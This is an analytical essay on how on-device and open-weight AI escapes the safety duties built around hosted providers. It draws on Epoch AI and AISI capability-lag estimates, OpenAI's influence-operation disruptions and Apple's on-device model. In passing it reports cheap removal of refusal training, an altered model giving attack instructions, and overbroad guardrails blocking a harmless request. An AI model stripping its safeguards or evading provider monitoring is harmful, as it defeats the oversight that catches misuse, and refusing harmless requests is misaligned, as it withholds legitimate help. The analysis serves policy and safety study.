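# On-device AI and the safety rules that assume a provider runs the model

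## Safety duties that assume the provider runs the model

On-device AI runs on hardware its user holds, such as a phone, a laptop or a gaming computer. More commonly, a company runs the model on its servers and users reach it over the internet, as with ChatGPT and Claude. This is called a hosted service. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it, and an endpoint is the server address that receives requests and returns answers. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) still describes hosted services as the main way large language models reach people.

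Running a model on one's own device became practical for ordinary users in 2023. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model. Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, release some of their models as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the weights. Free software now runs these models on home computers. Phone and browser makers have also built smaller models into their products, so people can use on-device inference without having chosen it.

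Safety rules for AI developed around hosted services. Companies promise, and governments increasingly require, that someone will monitor for misuse, enforce a usage policy, cut off offenders and report serious incidents. Many of these are endpoint duties, meaning that only someone who sees or controls requests at an endpoint can carry them out. A model running on a laptop has no endpoint, or has one that only the user operates.

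### One request, on a server and on a laptop

Suppose a user asks for an email in six languages, written as if from a bank's fraud department, that tells the reader to confirm a password. The request might come from a thief or from a firm that trains its staff to spot phishing.

Requests to a hosted service come in under an account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogued the controls that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered in May 2026, and all four companies could identify the customer and trace a request to the account. This is weaker than a bank's identity check, though Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents in some circumstances. The account holder has also accepted a usage policy, and if that policy forbids fraud, the company has contractual grounds to act against a customer who commits it.

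The company then screens the request. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) lists the usual layers: training that makes the model decline some requests, a hidden set of instructions (the system prompt) that limits what it will discuss, and filters that force a refusal when someone asks for prohibited content. The bank email might well pass all of them, since its text doesn't show whether a trainer or a thief asked for it. The account's other activity might, for example if the user asks for forty more versions by the evening and then how to copy a login page. The company can only notice this pattern if it keeps records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and the standard period on Google's business platform is 90 days. In the meantime, rate limits slow the account down, and the company can suspend it. If a bank later traces a wave of fraud to the service, the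 company can find the account, search for related ones and tell the authorities what happened.

The safeguards on provider-run models have gaps. For instance, OpenAI lets some business customers keep their content out of the abuse logs. Ansari also finds that the controls work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to moderate skill. A model on a laptop should therefore be compared with these imperfect safeguards.

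The same user now downloads an open-weight model and opens it in LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally. The site that supplied the file may know that someone downloaded it, but not what they type. The usage policy remains only in the licence. Some open-weight licences forbid uses such as misinformation and harassment, but nobody who could enforce them sees the breach. There are no filters unless the user installs them. No company keeps a log or sees the forty further versions, and there is no account to restrict or close. If the emails do harm, the bank or the police may notice, but the model's developer probably won't. If the developer does find out, it has no records to search.

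One safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse unsafe requests, but the user can remove it. Sokhansanj cites researchers who removed nearly all the safeguards from models of up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for under $200. Another group needed 100 examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card to make Meta's Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had originally refused. Both procedures left the models' general ability largely intact. Many users don't need to do this themselves, because other people publish altered versions that are ready to run.

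Four capacities lie under all these steps: seeing requests, refusing them, learning of harm, and changing the model afterwards.

| Duty | Sight of requests | Power to refuse | Knowledge of harm | Power to update | When the user runs the model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie requests to an account | needed | | | | Gone |
| Enforce the usage policy | needed | needed | | | Licence terms remain, but nobody sees a breach |
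| Screen prompts and answers | needed | needed | | | Only refusal training remains, and the user can remove it |
| Keep logs for investigators | needed | | | | Only what the user's own software saves |
| Suspend an abusive user | needed | needed | | | Gone |
| Report serious incidents | helps | | needed | | Possible if word reaches the developer from outside |
| Correct a fault after release | | | needed | needed | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies keep working |
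| Test the model before release | | | | | Survives |

The duties that require seeing users' requests all depend on the provider standing between the user and the model, so none of them can be met when the model runs on the user's device. Providers can still test a model before release, because that happens before anyone knows where the model will run. These tests are somewhat less useful, though, since a good result for a model with its safeguards on is little evidence of how a copy will behave once someone has removed them.

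### The assumption of a central operator

Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, argued in July 2025 that AI policy rests on an often unspoken assumption that models run in data centres, where identifiable companies control access, monitor use and moderate content. He finds this assumption in the EU's AI Act, China's regulations and the voluntary frameworks that companies sign. China, for example, puts filing, screening and labelling duties on those who offer AI services, and its national firewall blocks foreign sites. But someone can get a model past the firewall with a single download or a copy on a disk, and the model then runs without a network. To find out whether people were using local models to analyse private data or produce deepfakes, regulators would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj rejects as impractical and a violation of individual rights.

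*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a technical paper on how the computing power used to run a model adds to its ability, also concludes in passing that as models become small enough to run on private hardware, central oversight becomes harder to enforce and overseers have less to observe.

Sokhansanj also ran a small test, giving a few unsafe prompts to hosted services and to models on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. The hosted models refused to write election disinformation, except for the chatbot from the French company Mistral, which wrote it about American elections but not French ones. The models on the laptop generally complied, sometimes with a warning. When asked about political violence, the local models mostly refused too, but a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that someone had altered to remove its safety training gave instructions for attacks on buildings. Sokhansanj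 offers this as a demonstration and does not call it rigorous, which seems right, since the laptop ran smaller models than the hosted services did. Still, the violent answer resulted from the alteration, not simply from running the model on a laptop, and no hosting company was there to prevent it.

He argues more convincingly that the gap exists than that it causes damage. He concedes that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that the literature mostly extrapolates from hosted ones. Both problems are to be expected if he is right about visibility, but they leave the scale of the harm a guess.

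### Who still holds the controls

Sokhansanj uses "local AI" to mean open models that people run for themselves. This definition excludes much on-device inference, for which the table's last column would be different.

A company may install the model itself, usually as part of an operating system or a browser, and decide what it can do and when to update or replace it. Such a vendor-managed model runs on the user's hardware, and the vendor may never see a prompt. But the vendor can build refusals into the software around the model and decide which of the user's messages and files the model may read. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), a paper on AI built into operating systems, argues that local inference settles where the computation happens but not which uses of the information are justified. Because the vendor controls the model's access to that information, it is still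 the obvious party to hold to a duty about handling personal data.

In a second arrangement, an app developer packages a model, often an open-weight one, inside an app. The developer picks the model, writes the system prompt, decides whether to add filters, and can ship a corrected version. It sees requests only if it has built the app to send them back. The controls depend on the choices of a company that may be very small and may have had no part in training the model.

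With a user-run model, the user downloads the weights and runs them with software they choose. Nobody else has any of the four capacities. If the developer publishes a better model, the user doesn't have to switch to it.

A law that requires faulty models to be updated can therefore assign that duty to someone in the first two arrangements, but to no one in the third. A law that requires requests to be monitored may fail in all three unless it also requires vendors and app developers to build in reporting, which would start to erode the privacy that drew people to on-device AI.

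### Open weights on a rented server

Open weights and on-device inference can each occur without the other, though discussions of this subject tend to conflate them. A vendor-managed model can run on a phone while its weights stay secret. An open-weight model can run in a data centre, and the largest ones more or less have to. DeepSeek-R1, for example, needs several servers in its full form.

Because the weights are public, any hosting company can offer DeepSeek-R1, and the developer loses control of it just as it would if the model ran on a laptop. But the host is an enforcement point, meaning a person or company that authorities can identify, command and penalise, and whose actions affect the outcome. It has premises and a customer list, and a court can order it to hand over records or cut off a customer. Earlier work by Heim and colleagues describes providers of computing power as possible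 record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers for the state. Ansari draws on this work and argues that the idea applies to inference as well as training. Sokhansanj also thinks open models are easier to oversee in data centres than on local devices, because running them in a data centre takes investment and a physical presence.

Hosts differ in how much they can do. A host that sells answers from an open-weight model by the request can screen and log those requests just as OpenAI can. A host that rents out only the machine knows who pays and may know nothing about the prompts, but it can still cut off service. Ansari's controls cannot be applied to hardware at home, and he acknowledges that consumer machines limit the coverage of his ratings.

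### Deliberate avoidance and incidental escape

The whole movement to local hardware can look like regulatory arbitrage, a term from finance. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, used it in 1997 for transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" that differences in law create. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) gives a simple example. A bank holds a share worth $100, and the capital rules for shares cost it another 1 per cent, so its real outlay is $101. A derivative with the same payoff carries half that charge and costs $100.50, so the bank chooses the derivative. Trading would normally close a price gap between equivalent assets, but this gap lasts as long as the rule does because trading doesn't change the rule.

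Later scholars extended the term "regulatory arbitrage" beyond finance. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, compares definitions and finds that all of them involve strategically designing an activity to obtain a particular legal treatment. She separates jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits the law's different treatment of two things that do the same job. Minto, Prinz and Wulff (2021), in *A Risk Characterization of Regulatory Arbitrage in Financial Markets*, describe a form of categorical arbitrage close to the present subject, in which banks shift business to lightly regulated "shadow" lenders in the same country. For AI, regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while the substance of the activity stays the same.

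Individuals, as well as companies, can arrange their activities to avoid regulation. *Toward a General Theory of Regulatory Arbitrage*, by Gloukhovtsev, Schouten and Mattila, studies Finns who sail to Estonia for cheaper and less restricted alcohol. In 2015 Finnish consumers brought home more than 70 million litres from abroad, over twice what they bought in local bars and restaurants. A user who loses a hosted account for writing phishing emails and then downloads a model is doing much the same, as is a company that moves a feature onto its customers' phones to avoid a duty to keep logs.

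Most of the reasons for local AI in Sokhansanj's review, which he takes seriously, are unrelated to evading safety rules. Medical researchers have used local models to remove patients' identities from radiology reports. Lawyers worry that prompts in a third party's log could lead to a breach or lose a client the privilege that protects confidential advice. A local model has no fee per request and works on an aeroplane, and its supplier cannot raise the price or withdraw it. Its user also avoids the refusals of hosted services, which Sokhansanj thinks are often too broad, and the surveillance that a central log makes possible. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for such systems, says that on-device inference has become a mainstream design choice where privacy or quick response matters. People with these motives would run models locally even if there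 were no safety rules, so their escape from monitoring is a side effect.

The two overlap in one respect. The lawyer benefits from local AI because no outsider holds a record of the prompts, and the regulator sees that missing record as the gap. Yet the lawyer is, if anything, trying to obey a stricter rule, not a lighter one. Someone who leaves a hosted service because it blocks a political subject is harder to classify, because they are avoiding a company's policy, which may or may not reflect any law.

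Partnoy wants scholars judging regulatory arbitrage to ask what the people involved intended, and whether they reasonably believed that their transaction deserved the favourable treatment. Motive doesn't change the risk, since the log is missing whatever the user's reason, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Partnoy cites economists who attribute more than half of the recent growth in shadow banking to heavier regulation of ordinary banks. If users were running models locally for a similar reason, lighter duties on hosted services would bring many of them back. If they do so for confidentiality, cost and offline use, lighter duties would bring back few, and a rule harsh enough to stop them would fall mainly on hospitals and law firms. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, warns that the term has become a catch-all for legal avoidance, and that this loose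 usage encourages a belief that all regulation is futile. The term is more useful when kept for deliberately designed avoidance.

The second half of the definition is that the substance stays the same. A laptop can produce the same phishing email as a server only if the laptop's model is good enough to write it.

### What fits on a gaming card

A graphics card runs a model fastest when the model's weights fit in the card's own memory. A model with 32 billion parameters, a common size in 2025, needs 64 GB for its weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Nvidia's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of that year, has 32 GB, half of what the weights alone need.

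The way round this is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and gives up some precision. At 4 bits, half a byte, the same weights take 16 GB. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a slightly higher and more realistic figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter. It then adds about 6.6 GiB for the cache, where the software keeps its working record of a conversation of some 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), and 2 GiB for overheads. A GiB is a little more than a GB, and the card's 32 GB come to 29.8 of them. With those allowances, the 32-billion-parameter model works out as follows:

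| | Weights | Cache | Overhead | Total | Card holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 59.6 GiB | 6.6 GiB | 2.0 GiB | 68.2 GiB | 29.8 GiB |
| 4 bits | 16.1 GiB | 6.6 GiB | 2.0 GiB | 24.7 GiB | 29.8 GiB |

Epoch AI estimates that this card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. But models that reason at length before answering can produce 20,000 tokens, which Epoch AI estimates would need a 15 GiB cache. The 4-bit model then needs about 33 GiB and no longer fits without further compression or using some of the computer's ordinary memory, which slows it down.

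Running a model locally doesn't require a gaming card. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors and memory. This worked because the slow part of local inference is often moving the weights out of memory, and 4-bit weights leave much less to move. An expensive chip's faster arithmetic helps little with that step. The popular tools Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp. According to Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 7,681 changes to llama.cpp's code, it supported 104 model families by March 2026.

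They also found that individual volunteers made about 65 per cent of the changes to the standard engine of local AI in the early quarters, but about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over. The developers of the models did only about 7 per cent of the work of making them run. In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face, so one identifiable company now employs the people who look after the engine and runs the main site for downloading open-weight models.

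Hugging Face offers a limited point of enforcement. Lee and colleagues, who are concerned with concentrated power rather than safety, show that it can set defaults for which models people find, which file format they use and where the software looks first. But llama.cpp's MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and republish it, and installed copies keep working. An order to Hugging Face could therefore change what most people do by habit, but it would hardly hinder a determined user.

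### How far behind the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It set a size limit for each generation of card, 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 5090, and picked the strongest open models under that limit at each date. It then fitted one straight line to those models' scores over time and another to the scores of the overall leaders, and measured the lag as the average distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. It was 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, two exams of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

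These four measurements are not fully independent, since the composite index includes both exams. Epoch AI also cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure is consistent with this, although such votes have their own weaknesses. The estimate also assumes a card that cost a little under $2,500, and most people's computers can run only much smaller models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) says that models of this kind are within reach of billions of people, but that is true of smaller models than the ones Epoch AI measured. The same limit applies to its policy conclusion that whatever appears at the frontier will probably be widely available and unrestricted in under a year.

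The estimate is now more than a year old, and as of late October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer one for consumer cards. It does have newer figures for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that these were four months behind the closed frontier on its own combined index, a gap that had widened slightly since the previous October, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In October 2026 it found them 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. Models that fit on a gaming card are a subset of open-weight models, so they can't be closer to the frontier on the same measures and are probably further behind.

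The evidence for laptops is rougher. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracked the best open-weight model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro could run. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's memory stayed the same. The later model fits only when part of its weights are compressed to around two bits, which tends to reduce quality, so the 47 may overstate the model's performance on the laptop, though the upward trend is hard to doubt.

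How much the lag matters depends on the request. Writing the fraudulent bank email in six languages never required a frontier model. Sokhansanj cites a study in which open models that were already old by 2025 wrote election disinformation that people could not tell from human writing more than half the time, and the email is no harder to write. People have been able to do this kind of work without a provider's endpoint for some time. A request that only the best current model can handle still has to go through its developer's servers. When an open-weight model catches up a few months later, the request may still need a rented server.

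## Cyberattacks and influence campaigns: what a provider sees and what it cannot

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. People behind both had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned their accounts. Nearly seven weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the attackers' new speed and low cost partly to cheap open models. OpenAI could read what its customers had typed, while the NCSC worked from incidents that victims reported.

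### What OpenAI could observe

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian. The country block evidently didn't keep them out, but their language and disguised connections were clues that only the company receiving the requests could have had.

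OpenAI mostly saw the operators use ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a summary on a small news site. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

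The reports to the superior described a "Social Research Center", which claimed to be a research platform on India's relations with Latin America. The operators appear to have run it through an invented person called Mia Clark. The centre employed real people in Latin America, who did research in good faith and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own work, so a search for AI-written text would have missed it.

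A filter that refuses dangerous requests would have been little use here, because tidying up a memo to one's boss isn't dangerous. OpenAI could read many ordinary requests together, which helped it connect them to a campaign. If ChatGPT had refused the few obviously deceptive requests, the operators could have written those parts themselves, and OpenAI would still have identified them from the memos.

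Even so, the prompts gave OpenAI leads that it had to check against outside sources. In one memo, the operators claimed to have sent schools a fake email from Lima's regional education directorate in May 2026, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but it also found that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superior.

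The operators of the Iranian campaign posed as seven invented journalists. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the US and Iran, write pitches to editors, and produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The comments attracted little attention.

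Some of the evidence against the fake journalists came from companies other than OpenAI. One fake journalist, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), X's transparency information showed that his account connected through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's placed his account in Iran. An editor could have found this information without OpenAI's help.

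### What OpenAI did about it

Besides banning the accounts, OpenAI passed information on both campaigns to the authorities and published its findings. It rated each campaign's reach on a scale from 1 to 6. The Russian campaign scored 5, the first at that level that OpenAI has disrupted. The Iranian articles scored 4 and the comments 2. Publishing such findings is OpenAI's own practice, separate from any legal duty to report incidents.

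The company was less sure who its customers were, because an account with a provider is much weaker evidence of who someone is than of what they did. It saw signs that the Russian campaign was connected to an organisation called Politology or La Compania, which press reports describe as a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. OpenAI thought the Iranian accounts looked like the work of a commercial firm running campaigns for hire, but it couldn't say which one.

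OpenAI has used its position as a provider to investigate influence campaigns. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that generated batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram, apparently from different parts of the world, then posted them. On those platforms alone, the comments would have looked like the views of unconnected people, but OpenAI could see that they had one origin. In another investigation, published in August 2026, OpenAI started from some AI-generated posts and found a much larger Russian operation built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work.

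### The same campaign with a model on a laptop

If the Russian operators had used an open-weight model on their own laptops, the campaign would probably have gone ahead much as it did, because such models can easily translate, edit and summarise. The fake email would still have reached the Peruvian schools, reporters would have covered it, and fact-checkers would have examined the leaked documents. The Social Research Center would still have had a website and a staff.

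With a local model, nobody would have had the set of memos tying these things together. Huo (2026) writes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the findings shed light on campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. So outsiders could notice parts of the campaign without the provider, but they hadn't worked out who was behind them. With a local model, they might not have found out for a long time, or until an employee grew suspicious.

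Providers also lose the power to ban users, but this loss is probably smaller. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI was increasingly finding people who spread their work over several models. A ban delays such users and removes one of their tools. Because their work is spread out, each provider sees only part of it, and operators who move the revealing part to a model on a laptop can keep using hosted services for the rest.

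### Who can notice an AI-assisted break-in

The attacks in the NCSC's warning used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model carry out an intrusion with little human direction. Security teams developed them to test defences, and attackers now use them too. The frameworks search everything a target exposes to the internet and rapidly try one weakness after another. The attacks caused problems ranging from outages to compromised systems. Artex, the framework attracting most attention, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

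The NCSC said that attackers turned to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" for the model itself. The resellers illicitly sell access to an API, the channel through which software sends requests to a hosted model. These requests still reach the provider's servers, where the provider can screen them. But the account is the reseller's, so the provider may see many customers' requests mixed together without knowing who sent them. An open model, by contrast, may have no provider watching, or it may run on the servers of a company that could watch if it chose to.

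| How the attacker reaches the model | Who could read the requests | Who knows something about the customer | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account with the provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| Resold access to a hosted model | The provider, perhaps the reseller | The reseller | The provider, by closing the reseller's account |
| Open model, with a host selling the answers | The host | The host | The host |
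| Open model on a rented machine | Usually only the attacker | The host | The host |
| Open model on the attacker's own machine | Only the attacker | Nobody | Nobody |

The NCSC's phrase doesn't distinguish between these, so its warning isn't evidence that many attackers run models at home. Some may, but a cheap open model on a rented server fits the description just as well.

In all of these arrangements, the attack has to reach the target's network, where it leaves traces. The frameworks try so many things so fast that defenders can spot the activity in their system logs. The NCSC considers the attacks easy to detect for now, but warns that later frameworks may do more to hide their activity. The people best placed to notice an attack are therefore the target's own security staff, the firms they hire, and agencies like the NCSC that can compare incidents across many organisations.

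Security firms can sometimes learn a lot about how an attacker used the model. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The company tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target, asked for a way in, and gave almost no further guidance. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. He also said that older open models, such as DeepSeek's, work well enough for many of these groups when combined with good supporting software, and that the models' safeguards are easy to overcome.

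Attackers occasionally leave their own records exposed. Bot Mutiny relays a report that someone who attacked South Korean banks with Artex and Anthropic's Claude had left session histories from Claude's coding tool in directories open to the internet. Software for running local models can also save conversations, so investigators who seize or find an attacker's computer may recover records that no provider ever held. But they need to get lucky or already know whose computer to look for.

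A provider might see someone preparing an attack, but the network traces begin only when the attack does, and 90 minutes is not long to respond. The traces also reveal little about who is responsible, which was a problem with the Russian memos too. Investigators used to group attacks by the malicious software involved, but analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each target, which makes this harder.

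### How capable the open models are at hacking

Losing a provider's oversight matters more if the model is good at hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching each open model to the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

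AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest were meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the 8 hardest would challenge someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

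The second kind of test was a simulated company network in which a model had to carry an attack through 32 steps across roughly 20 machines. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The upper end of the estimate comes from this comparison. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leader in hacking even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may be bad at very long tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so getting through one is easier than attacking a well-run company.

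In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found that they lagged closed models by 6 to 10 months. The gap had therefore narrowed, at least up to the level that closed models reached in February 2026. In April two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 didn't match them, and AISI cautions that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon an open model will.

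Later evidence supports this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in mid-July. In preliminary tests, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the newest closed models. The lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI measured in October is at the upper end of AISI's range, as one would expect if open models were still catching up with the April jump.

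The most capable models have since improved again. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open models took another four to seven months to catch up, similar ability would become available without a provider's oversight between April and July 2027. This extrapolation is only a rough guide to how much time defenders may have.

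The lag AISI measured doesn't apply to laptops, because the largest open models need servers. Anyone who wants the capability AISI measured has to own servers or rent them, and renting again involves a host that knows who is paying. Price gives attackers little reason to avoid hosts. At the developers' advertised rates, one full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can buy an attempt from a host for about a dollar would move to a private machine mainly for secrecy, and would usually have to accept a weaker model.

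### How much the missing oversight costs

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. The resulting harm depends on how much those safeguards and the provider's monitoring were preventing, and the evidence on that is incomplete.

In Sokhansanj's comparison, the laptop's models refused less often than the hosted ones. That result is suggestive at best, because the test was small and recorded only whether a model would answer. A provider can still detect a campaign after its hosted model has answered, as OpenAI did.

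OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but nobody knows how many it missed, so the number can't be turned into a success rate. The Iranian campaign's first known article appeared in July 2025 and its last in October 2026. OpenAI may have been watching for part of those fifteen months, and the operators may not have used ChatGPT for every article, but the monitoring didn't stop the campaign early. OpenAI said that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Losing ChatGPT would have slowed the operators down but not stopped them.

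For biology there is at least a randomised trial, which Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It involved 153 novices in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. If a model gives novices so little practical help, removing its refusals can't add much danger from them. But a trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and it didn't cover people who already have laboratory skills.

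Models have also improved a great deal since the trial, which makes it weaker evidence about the best hosted models. This matters less for models on consumer hardware, which lag behind. If the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI estimated for gaming cards also applied to biology, home computers would have reached the level of the trial's models only between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. These dates are tentative, because a lag in one field may not hold in another, and AISI says its own figure is for cyber ability alone.

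Some commentators think the question is already out of date in cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare argues that open-weight models are now extremely useful for various offensive tasks, and that the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe they can keep such abilities from malicious users. This seems right for the abilities open models already have, but is less convincing for the newest ones. Closed models still had a lead of some months, and defenders with early access can use that time to fix weaknesses before open models can find them.

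The best reason to think the loss is bearable is the NCSC's statement that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new. An organisation that installs security updates and limits what each user and machine can reach is safer whether the attacker's model runs in a data centre or on the attacker's own device. Many organisations don't do this, and the NCSC's point is that AI has made this neglect more dangerous, since an agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

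Influence campaigns have no equivalent of a security update. A school in Lima can call the education directorate to ask whether an email is real, and an editor can insist on a video call with a new freelancer. These checks also work wherever the model runs, but each depends on someone having a reason to be suspicious.

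## Models built into phones and browsers by Apple and Google

Someone who switches from ChatGPT to the model built into an iPhone escapes OpenAI's scrutiny, but Apple still decides what that model will answer. Apple trains the model, adds filters and can replace it through a software update. Google does much the same with Gemini Nano, a small language model that it supplies to Android phones and the Chrome browser. Both companies have largely given up seeing requests to these vendor-managed models but have kept most of their other powers over them.

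### Apple's on-device model

Apple introduced its current models in June 2026. Two of them, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, run on the device. Core has 3 billion parameters. Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, so the device can keep most of the weights in storage and load the ones a request needs. Larger models run on servers, in a system Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says this system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple.

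App developers use Apple's on-device model through a set of programming tools called the Foundation Models framework. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, uses a diary app as an example. The developer writes standing instructions, which might tell the model to help people write entries by asking about their day. What the user types goes to the model as a prompt. Apple trained the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's prompts, but it admits this can fail.

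Filters, which Apple calls guardrails, check the instructions and prompt given to the model and the answer it produces. If they block something, the app receives an error and the developer decides what to tell the user. Apple also expects developers to add protections that suit their apps, such as an allergy warning beside a generated recipe, and it holds them responsible for the result.

The filters sometimes block harmless requests. In August 2026, a developer testing a sports app reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the filters had blocked a factual request about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. Apple offers a looser setting, but it covers only plain text, and the app needed structured data. Another developer posted *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* on Apple's forum after requests that had worked for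 weeks began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple's reply didn't confirm a change, but Apple had told developers to expect continuing updates to the model and its safety system. An app can therefore start behaving differently even when its own code hasn't changed.

Apple's developer agreement requires anyone using the framework to follow Apple's acceptable-use rules and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them. If a developer breaks the agreement, Apple can revoke the certificates used to sign the developer's software. On a Mac, this may stop the app from running even if the user got it outside Apple's store. Apple also limits what people can do with the model on their own computers. Its command-line tool can make the model available to other programs on a Mac, but the legal notice bars programmatic use "except as expressly permitted". One developer asked, in *Is programmatic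 use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app*, whether an app could use the tool this way.

Under its terms for users, Apple can change or disable any of its AI features without notice and end a person's access for breaking the rules. It may judge unreasonable use by the number, frequency and complexity of requests. The terms cover both on-device and server features, but Apple doesn't explain in them how it would learn what someone had asked a model running entirely on their phone.

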